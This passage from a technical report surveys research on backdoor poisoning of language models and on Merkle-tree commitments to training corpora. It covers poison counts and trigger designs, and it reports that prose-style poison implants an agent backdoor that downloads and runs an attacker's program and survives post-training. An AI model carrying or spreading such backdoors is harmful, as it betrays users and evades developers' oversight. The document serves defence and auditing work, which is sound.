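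The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between those two counts. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about one in every 620,000 tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260-billion-token corpus. The share of poisoned tokens fell by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest and the largest model in the table, but the outcome hardly changed. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

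In the main comparison, the larger models also trained on more clean text. The extra text might weaken the poison while the extra parameters help the model learn faster from a few examples, and the two effects could cancel out. Runs with half and double the usual clean text hold model size constant and show no dilution, but they vary the clean text only by a factor of four. An attacker doesn't need to know whether the effects cancel out as long as developers enlarge models and corpora together. The question matters more for a small model trained on a very large corpus, such as Dolma 3 Mix, which is about 23 times as large as the biggest corpus in these experiments.

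Documents also vary in length, so counting them is an imprecise measure. The estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 documents was based on an assumed comment length of roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues were more than 30 times as long. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments would be enough, so the two numbers can't be combined to conclude that they would.

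### Spreading the poison through training

Training a large model from scratch for every test would have cost too much, so for their next experiments Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned documents mixed into the data. This time the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is harder to learn than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensible text.

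Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches occurred (every batch, every second or every fifth). Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. However, when poisoned batches contained a higher share of poison, it took more poisoned examples to have the same effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text. Since each batch produces one update, a hundred poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than the same hundred spread over many. Poisoned text scattered across a web crawl would be spread thinly anyway, which suits an attacker best.

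To test whether timing matters, the researchers took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. All three learned the language switch within about four batches, so the amount of clean text they had already been trained on made no difference. But four batches hold about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay constant as the corpus grows, but it varies with the behaviour and the arrangement of the data.

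Training on clean text after the poison weakened the backdoor. Attack success declined slowly over at least 1,700 further batches, at different speeds for different mixtures of poison. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why the speeds differed. In a related run, the clean text made the backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off too. Further training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept working fairly well, so an auditor guessing at triggers would have fewer similar phrases that could reveal the backdoor.

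The researchers didn't post-train the 72 models, so these results don't show what would reach the users of a finished assistant. They did simulate post-training on the Pythia model, with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and attack success fell almost to zero. But those examples were the exact opposite of the implanted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples to counter it. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor that produces gibberish is harder to remove. It clearly survived post-training with a million tokens of poison, but they didn't claim the same for 100,000. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two.

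### Clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

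They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the GPT-3.5-turbo results and arrived at

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the rate is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each further poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent shrinks towards zero the success rate climbs towards 100%. Solving for *β* shows that the number an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is extremely slow growth. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned ones. The formula is better on the trend than on the level, since it puts 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. For the Pythia runs, the best fit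 didn't include the size of the dataset at all.

Other settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Order also mattered in the Llama experiments, where poisoned examples at the very start of fine-tuning had lost most of their effect by the end and evenly spread ones worked best.

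*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in attacks that make a model reproduce its private training examples nearly word for word. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate at which one model did this stayed between about 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000. Doubling the number of poisoned examples also made little difference, and in one test 50 worked slightly better than 100.

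#### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name, and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect.

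Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task of continuing number lists, which never comes up in ordinary chat. The clean lists show the same task without the hidden influence of German, and that leaves the name as the explanation. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary chat when the name is present is

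*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* express how hard it is to train the model to associate the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, *L* is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The number of poisoned examples caps *L* at 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones.

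This is more evidence that the share of poisoned data poorly predicts its effect, but it comes from fine-tuning small models and may not apply to pretraining. When batches averaged less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. In a run like Olmo 3's, with several hundred thousand batches, 250 poisoned documents would leave almost every batch clean.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

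A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, and users would soon notice it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result for 250 documents doesn't show that so few documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour much closer to data theft. They used an AI agent that controls a computer by typing commands, and wanted it to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing whenever it met a trigger.

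The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents averaging roughly 200 tokens each. Post-training used only clean data, starting with general instructions and computer commands, then preferences for safe answers, and finally tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. They ran about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, 32 times per prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the harmful command. The table shows this measure and the single-attempt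 success rate, both after all post-training and averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

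Counting one hit in 32 attempts as a success favours the attacker, but Hu and colleagues point out that a deployed agent may meet the same trigger many times. Even on a single attempt, the largest model ran the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger. It did so as often for file paths that were absent from the poison as for those that were in it. Post-training barely affected this backdoor, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. The backdoor was often much weaker straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of an agent's requests, so an auditor who tested only the pretrained model could easily have underestimated it.

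The backdoor was also well hidden. Without the trigger, the post-trained models never produced the harmful command on ordinary test requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack prompts. They scored within a point of clean models on standard benchmarks.

#### Prose worked better than examples

The success rates in the table come from poisoned documents written as ordinary prose, in the style of manuals, forum answers or notes on software changes. They stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method of using sample dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With dialogues, the largest model's success rate after post-training was only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and zero for the rare one.

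They suggest that a dialogue teaches a habit of responding in a certain way, which clean dialogues in post-training can overwrite. Prose teaches something closer to a belief about what a situation requires, and nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Whatever the reason, this is bad for developers, because a filter could look for stray chat transcripts in a web crawl, but a paragraph in a technical manual doesn't stand out. Both kinds of document contain the command itself, so someone who knew what to look for could find them by searching, which isn't true of every poisoning attack.

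#### Smaller doses

If each of the half a million documents were a comment on somebody else's page, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages at the survival rate in the previous section. Hu and colleagues therefore tested smaller doses on the largest model, using prose and the rare trigger, with one training run at each dose. Success fell from 20.0% in the full-dose run to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a poison rate of 0.0005%. The difference between the last two figures is presumably noise, since the smaller dose is very unlikely to have worked better than one 20 times as large. At a rate of 1.4%, about 14 prompts in 1,000 produced at least one hit in 32 attempts, and 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. The same tasks without the trigger produced no hits.

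Hu and colleagues tried the attack with 250 documents in five runs that covered all three model sizes, and none produced a single hit after post-training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because at 200 tokens per document, 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what the gibberish experiments used. The run with 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens is a closer match. A dose of that size was enough to implant gibberish in a pretrained model, but after full post-training it left only a trace of a harmful command.

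Some of the runs at lower doses gave each model a corpus in proportion to its size, which allows a rough test of count against rate. Three runs had the same trigger, the same style of poison and the same number of documents, 50,000:

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Poison rate | Success, at least 1 hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
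| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results differ too much for only the count to matter, and the first is not the highest, as it would be if only the rate mattered. The results also don't rise steadily with model size. But each row is a single run, and chance strongly affects this attack. At the full dose, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seed ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. So it remains unclear whether the count or the rate matters more for harmful actions. The evidence also has a large gap for the most worrying combination, the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues report no runs of it between 250 documents, which had no effect, and the full 0.1%, which worked almost every time.

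### Larger models

The largest models in these pretraining experiments have 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger. It is therefore important to know whether the risk grows with model size, but the studies disagree.

Hu and colleagues found that, at the full dose, the attack succeeded more often in larger models for both triggers, with no sign of levelling off, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although some of its results come from a single run. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but Hubinger's team had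 inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that model size clearly mattered for only one of their four behaviours, prompt leaking. When Graf and colleagues measured preferences for one company over another, larger models lost more of the effect in post-training.

These results may not conflict, since the studies measured different things. Training on ordinary chat can remove a general preference, but such chat rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so a larger model, with more capacity, may keep a backdoor without affecting its other behaviour. If so, size would increase the risk from backdoors in particular. But the evidence comes from a few behaviours and mostly small models, and the largest of the three sizes Hu and colleagues tested is less than seven times the smallest.

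A developer can't assume that a few hundred poisoned documents are harmless because the corpus is huge, since experiments with simple outputs have refuted that at every size tested. The count is less reliable as a forecast of what an attacker could do. The figure of 250 is for making a model break down after a fixed phrase, before any post-training, and may not apply to other behaviours.

### Overall quality depends on the share

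Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and here the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with varying shares of poison, either gibberish or passages that switched language. They ignored whether the trigger worked and measured how well each model predicted clean text. If *ε* is the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with an identical model trained without poison, roughly followed a power law:

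Δ(*ε*) ≈ *C* *ε*^*a*

The values of *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and during training, and *a* was generally not a whole number. This surprised Halder and colleagues, because a simple argument implies that *a* should be 2. A little poison moves the weights away from their best values for clean text by a distance proportional to *ε*. The error on clean text is at its minimum at those values, so a small move raises it in proportion to *ε*², and doubling the poison should quadruple the increase in error.

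To explain the difference, Halder and colleagues studied a simplified model in which a few rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Giving these examples little weight makes a learner harder to poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, and this can produce a fractional exponent. The exponent also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If the chance of an example larger than *t* falls as *t*^(−*q*), the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when parameters and data grow together, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is far more plentiful. For *q* = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the exponent from a small experiment will hold for a much larger run.

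General damage and backdoors therefore respond differently as a corpus grows. If the exponent is 1 and a developer makes the corpus ten times as large without adding poisoned documents, the damage to overall quality falls to a tenth. The backdoor works as well as before if the result of Souly and colleagues still holds at that scale. A drop in benchmark scores might alert a developer to a great deal of junk in a corpus, but a few hundred poisoned documents would cause no visible drop.

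## Committing to the corpus with hashes and Merkle trees

A few hundred documents among billions can implant a behaviour in a model, so a useful record of a corpus has to cover every document exactly. A single hash of the whole corpus does this, but to check one page against it, an auditor would have to download and hash all the other pages too. With a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, the auditor can check that page using about a kilobyte of extra data. The developer chooses which bytes to hash, builds the tree and publishes its top value, the root, before training starts. A mistake at any of these steps can leave a record that looks sound but is weak evidence of what the corpus contains.

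### What a hash has to withstand

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The usual choice for datasets is SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits (32 bytes). The same file always gives the same output, and changing a single comma produces an output with no visible relation to the old one.

An outsider trying to get around a commitment might take a page already in the corpus and search for a poisoned page with the same hash. A dishonest developer has an easier task because they control both files. They could make many trivial changes to a clean document and a poisoned one, look for a clean version and a poisoned version with the same hash, then train on the poisoned version and show the auditor the clean one. Against a good 256-bit hash, the outsider needs about 2^256 attempts. The developer needs about 2^128, because they can compare every clean version with every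 poisoned one. At a billion billion attempts a second, 2^128 attempts would take about ten trillion years.

Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. With MD5, an older function that some download tools still offer, an ordinary laptop can produce such a pair in seconds. MD5 still detects accidental damage to a file, but a developer could cheat by making two files with the same hash and swapping one for the other.

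### Choosing the bytes

A web page exists in three versions by the time a model is trained on it: the raw server response, the extracted text and the tokens. If the developer hashes the raw response, an auditor can compare it with Common Crawl's own copy, but has to rerun the extraction to see the text used in training. A hash of the extracted text covers what the filters and any human readers examined. The tokens are closest to the training, but nobody can read them without the right tokeniser. An auditor can get from one version to the next only with the exact software the developer used, so it is safest to commit to all three versions and the software.

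Text that looks identical on a screen can consist of different bytes. Software can store *é* as one character or as an *e* followed by an accent, and it can list the fields of a record in any order. The developer therefore needs a fixed serialisation, a rule that turns each document into exactly one string of bytes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for valuing training data, keeps the fields of each record in a fixed order. It also rounds a model's weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, because small numerical differences would otherwise change the hash. The serialisation rule must also mark where one field ends and the next begins. If it joined a record's number directly to its label, record 1 with label 23 and record 12 with label 3 would both become 123.

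#### Labels and order

A hash of the content alone doesn't detect changes to labels or other metadata. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small model to recognise vehicles by their sound, after relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so the attack was less subtle than 0.5% suggests. Relabelling didn't change the audio files, so their hashes would still have matched. Dahme proposes hashing each recording's identifier, label and file hashes together.

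In a text corpus, the metadata includes the address and capture date, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also commits to licences and preprocessing. If the text and metadata are hashed together, the developer can't correct a date without changing the document's hash. Hashing them separately, and then hashing the two results together, makes it clear which of them changed and lets the developer show an auditor one without the other.

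The commitment should also cover training order. Poisoned examples can have more or less effect depending on when they appear in training, so two runs on identical documents can produce different models. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposes a tree that covers the hashes of the data, the training order, the settings and the initial weights, so that a verifier can repeat the run exactly. Even without a repeat, a committed order shows how often the developer used each page, which matters because the Olmo 3 recipe can include a good page seven times. Hashing the batches as the training program reads them would also avoid the problem with the released Olmo 3 mixes, which are reconstructions of what the runs sampled.

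### Building the tree

The best-documented rules for building such a tree come from Certificate Transparency, a system for keeping public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification of its second version, define two operations:

leaf(*d*) = HASH(0x00 ‖ *d*)

node(*l*, *r*) = HASH(0x01 ‖ *l* ‖ *r*)

Here *d* is a document, *l* and *r* are the hashes of a node's left and right children, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 mark leaves and internal nodes, respectively. The developer hashes each document into a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

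Nobody wants to compute SHA-256 by hand, but a toy hash that keeps only the last two digits of a sum works in the same way. Let each document be a number, let a leaf be the last two digits of 7*d* + 3, and let a node be the last two digits of 3*l* + 7*r* + 1. The two different formulas do the job of the prefixes. A corpus of four documents, 12, 45, 31 and 80, gives this tree:

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Hash |
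|---|---|---|
| Leaf A (document 12) | 7 × 12 + 3 = 87 | 87 |
| Leaf B (document 45) | 7 × 45 + 3 = 318 | 18 |
| Leaf C (document 31) | 7 × 31 + 3 = 220 | 20 |
| Leaf D (document 80) | 7 × 80 + 3 = 563 | 63 |
| Node AB | 3 × 87 + 7 × 18 + 1 = 388 | 88 |
| Node CD | 3 × 20 + 7 × 63 + 1 = 502 | 02 |
| Root | 3 × 88 + 7 × 2 + 1 = 279 | 79 |

Suppose an auditor knows only the root, 79, and that the corpus has four documents. The developer provides document 31, says it is the third, and includes an inclusion proof of two hashes, 63 and 88. The auditor computes the leaf, 7 × 31 + 3 = 220, and keeps the last two digits, 20. The third document is on the left of its pair, so the auditor puts 63 on the right and gets 3 × 20 + 7 × 63 + 1 = 502, which becomes 02. That pair is on the right of the tree, so 88 goes on the left, giving 3 × 88 + 7 × 2 + 1 = 279. The last two digits, 79, match the root, so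 the proof holds, and the auditor did not need to see the other three documents.

If the developer had handed over 32 instead, the same steps would have ended in 26. But document 131 would have passed, because 7 × 131 + 3 = 920 also ends in 20. A Merkle tree therefore reliably detects a substituted document only if its hash function makes it hard to find another document with the same hash.

#### Prefixes and odd numbers

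Without separate prefixes for leaves and nodes, the same root could stand for two different corpora. A node is the hash of 64 bytes, made up of the two 32-byte hashes below it. A developer could present those 64 bytes as a document, and its leaf hash would equal the node. A corpus of four articles would then have the same root as a corpus of two 64-byte strings of gibberish. A human reader would notice the gibberish, but software that only verifies proofs would accept it.

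The number of documents in a corpus is rarely a power of two, so they usually can't be paired evenly at every level of the tree. Laurie and colleagues put the largest power of two smaller than the total in the left subtree and the rest in the right. Seven documents therefore split into four and three, and the number of documents fully determines the tree's shape. Xu and colleagues use a simpler method, without prefixes, that duplicates the last hash on any level with an odd number of hashes. With that method, a corpus of three documents has the same root as a corpus of four that consists of those three documents followed by a second copy of the third.

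The ambiguity can be much larger than one copy. Five documents have the same root as eight in which the fifth appears four times, because the duplication repeats on the next level. Similarly, a corpus of 2^30 + 1 documents has the same root as one of 2^31 documents in which half are copies of the last. The effect of poison depends on how often a model sees it, so a record that can't distinguish one copy from a billion has a serious flaw. Publishing the number of documents with the root fixes this, and the checks in *RFC 9162* require that number.

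### A billion documents

Doubling the corpus adds one hash to each proof. A tree over 2^30 documents, about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels above the leaves, so a proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A proof for a document in Dolma 3 Mix, which has 3.87 billion documents, would need at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. For the 252.6 billion web documents that the Olmo 3 pipeline started from, a proof would need at most 38 hashes.

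Storage is also manageable. The leaf hashes for 2^30 documents take up 34 GB, and the nodes above them take up about the same amount. The developer could avoid storing most of this by keeping only the hashes from the tenth level upwards, about 67 MB in total, and rehashing a block of 1,024 documents whenever somebody asks for a proof.

Hashing is fast enough that compute time is no reason to skip it. Documents in Dolma 3 Mix average about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 6 kilobytes, so 2^30 of them would come to about 6.4 terabytes. One processor core would hash them in just under two hours at a gigabyte a second, a realistic speed for a chip with built-in SHA-256 instructions. Sixty-four cores could do it in two minutes, but few storage systems could deliver the text that quickly. The developer already has to read all of this text to tokenise it.

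### Proving absence, hiding contents and deleting documents

An ordinary Merkle tree can show that a document is in the corpus but not that one is absent. A developer may want to prove absence, for instance to show that the corpus doesn't contain the questions from a public test. Sorting the leaves by hash makes this possible. The toy leaves in sorted order are 18, 20, 63 and 87. A document with hash 50 would have to lie between 20 and 63, so inclusion proofs showing that these two leaves are next to each other also show that the document isn't in the corpus.

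A sorted tree can reliably prove that a document is absent only if the developer sorted every leaf, because a leaf that is out of order could escape notice. An auditor can check the order from the list of leaf hashes without reading any documents. A sparse tree avoids the problem by reserving a place for each of the 2^256 possible hashes, nearly all of which stay empty. A document's hash determines its place, and the developer proves absence by showing that the place is empty. All empty branches at a given level have the same known value, so neither side needs to store or send them. For a billion documents, a proof needs only about 30 other hashes.

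Both methods prove only that an exact string of bytes is missing. If the corpus contains the same test question with an extra space, the proof of absence is still valid. Sorting also discards the training order, which the developer then has to commit to separately.

#### Salts

Leaf hashes can reveal which web pages are in the corpus, even if the developer doesn't intend them to. Anyone who sees a leaf hash, perhaps as part of the proof for a neighbouring document, can hash a web page in the same format and check whether the two match. With the full list of leaf hashes, they could test every page in Common Crawl and reconstruct most of the web part of the corpus. Berghoff argues that hashes from the middle of a tree reveal nothing about the data, which is a fair assumption for private records that nobody can guess but a poor one for the leaves of a corpus of public web pages.

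The standard remedy is a salt, also called a nonce, which is a random string that the developer hashes together with the document:

leaf(*d*) = HASH(0x00 ‖ *salt* ‖ *d*)

An outsider who doesn't know the salt can't test a guess about a document against its hash. Xu and colleagues use a nonce when they commit to a model's weights, but their formula for a dataset's documents omits it. Each document needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt for one document would expose all the others to guessing. The developer can generate all the salts from a single secret key instead of storing a billion of them.

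With salts, a newspaper that has the leaf hashes can no longer check for itself whether its articles are in the corpus, and has to ask the developer. Salts also interfere with proofs of absence, because an auditor who doesn't know a document's salt can't work out where the document would have been. Sorting by web address instead would solve this, but the auditor would then need to see the addresses.

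#### Deletions

The developer may have to delete a page to comply with a court order or somebody's legal right to have their personal data erased. If the developer deletes the text and the salt but keeps the leaf hash, proofs for all the other documents still work, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the deleted page. The developer then publishes a new root for the reduced corpus and a list of the removed leaves. An auditor can rebuild both trees from the leaf hashes to confirm that nothing else changed.

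A model trained before the deletion learned from the page, so the old Merkle root has to stay in that model's record. Deletion also gives a dishonest developer a pretext for removing poisoned documents before an audit. The auditor can't read the deleted documents, but can count them and ask for the legal request behind each deletion.

### Checking downloads against hashes

Hashes protect people who download a dataset only if the hashes cover the right data and somebody checks the download against them. Carlini and colleagues found failures of both kinds. The maintainers of LAION-5B had released a version with hashes, but these covered the text of the URLs and captions, not the images.

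FaceScrub and PubFig, two older datasets of faces, came with hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program, so people used scripts that other users had written. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a second script afterwards.

Six datasets adopted the researchers' checks and now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang). The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had observed, but users have to turn it on. Three large image datasets that appeared after the first version of the study, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no such hashes.

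A strict check also throws away a great deal of good data. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original images of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

A user who required matching hashes would therefore have rejected 1.8 million images, 62% of those still online, and kept a third of the dataset. Most of the rejected images had probably just been resized or re-encoded, since the researchers' earlier search of CC3M had found no sign of an attack.

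#### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash gives similar results for images that look similar, so it would accept most of these innocent changes. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes for this reason. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning. Many different images share a perceptual hash by design, and an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

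Fingerprints of whole datasets involve the same trade-off. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that uses MinHash, a method for estimating how much two datasets overlap. MinHash applies many different hash functions to the items in a dataset and records the smallest value from each. The chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals the fraction of their combined items that appear in both. An auditor could use this to check whether a developer's corpus is largely a copy of a known one without seeing the text, but the fingerprint would almost never reveal a small attack. If someone added 250 documents to Dolma 3 Mix, a fingerprint of 1,000 such values would change in only about one case in 15,000, whereas a Merkle root would always change.

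For text, developers can avoid this trade-off by working from snapshots such as Common Crawl's.

### Publishing the root

A root that only the developer has seen doesn't commit them to a corpus, because they could train on one corpus, clean it up and compute the root afterwards. A timestamp partly prevents this. The developer sends the root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result, so anyone can later check that the root existed by that time. But the timestamp doesn't show when training began. If the developer derives the run's random seed from the root, the run can't have started before the root existed, though an auditor would have to verify that the run used that seed.

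Timestamps don't protect against a developer who prepares several roots. The developer could timestamp ten versions of the corpus, from clean to heavily poisoned, and later reveal whichever one suited them. They could also give a regulator one root and customers another. To prevent this, everyone has to see the same complete list of the developer's commitments.

#### Transparency logs

Certificate Transparency solved a similar problem for websites. A browser accepts a site as genuine if it has a certificate from a recognised authority. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for a site to the wrong person, and the site's owner may never find out. In the scheme Laurie and colleagues describe, certificates go into public append-only logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within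 a fixed period. After that period, anyone holding the timestamp can demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke the commitment.

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. For a pretraining corpus, an entry might list the developer's name, the model, the root, the number of documents and the serialisation rule. Everyone could see a second entry for the same model, and the developer would have to explain it.

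The log itself is a Merkle tree, and its operator needs a way to show that old entries haven't been changed. Suppose a log has four entries and the root 79, as in the toy example. Three more entries arrive, which together hash to 40, so the new root is 3 × 79 + 7 × 40 + 1 = 518, or 18. To prove that entries were only added, the operator sends a consistency proof, which here is the single hash 40. An auditor who wrote down the old root combines 79 with 40, gets 18, which matches the new root, and knows that the first four entries are still the same. When the old size isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but at most about log₂ *n* + 1 for a log with *n* entries. For a million entries that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

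*RFC 9162* also defines roles for the people who watch a log. Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that shouldn't exist, while auditors check the log's promises and its consistency. An auditor who finds a violation of the log's rules usually has signed proof of it.

#### Split views and witnesses

Consistency proofs can't stop a dishonest log operator from keeping two histories, one for the regulator and one for everybody else, because each history would be consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users must therefore treat a log as a trusted third party. They suggest "gossip", in which users compare the roots they have received, but leave the details to future research.

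Independent witnesses are a more organised defence against a log that shows different histories to different users. A witness remembers the last root it saw from a log, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Users then ignore any root without enough signatures. If they require signatures from three of five witnesses, for example, a log with two conflicting histories needs three signatures for each. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so at least one witness would have to break the rules by signing both. The protection depends on choosing witnesses who wouldn't all give in to the same pressure, so a rival government might not trust five companies in the developer's own country.

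#### Where the comparison breaks down

Two features of the web's system don't carry over to corpora. First, browsers can refuse certificates that aren't in a log, so authorities have a strong reason to log them. Nothing comparable happens to a model whose developer never logged its corpus, so regulators, large customers or the sites that host models would have to require logging. Second, the web's logs contain the certificates themselves, so site owners can find false ones. A corpus's entry would be a Merkle root, which is 32 bytes that look random. A monitor would see that a developer had committed to something, but not whether the corpus was poisoned.

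Carlini and colleagues want maintainers of public datasets to log every URL, caption and hash they distribute, in a system like Certificate Transparency. Outsiders could then check for expired domains and wrong captions, and an attacker who took over a maintainer's account couldn't secretly send altered lists to selected users.

### Signing tools

The software industry has built many of the tools for this, though mainly for finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format lists files with their hashes and adds one digital signature over the whole list, which lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key approved it. The list can include datasets as well as weights and tokenisers. The signature is stored in a separate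 file, so the originals don't have to be repackaged.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded them, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. An attacker can replace both a file and the hash published beside it so that the two match, but can't sign the new list of hashes without the publisher's key. For web data, however, "the right bytes" only means the bytes that the publisher approved, so neither a hash nor a signature is evidence that the corpus is free of poison.

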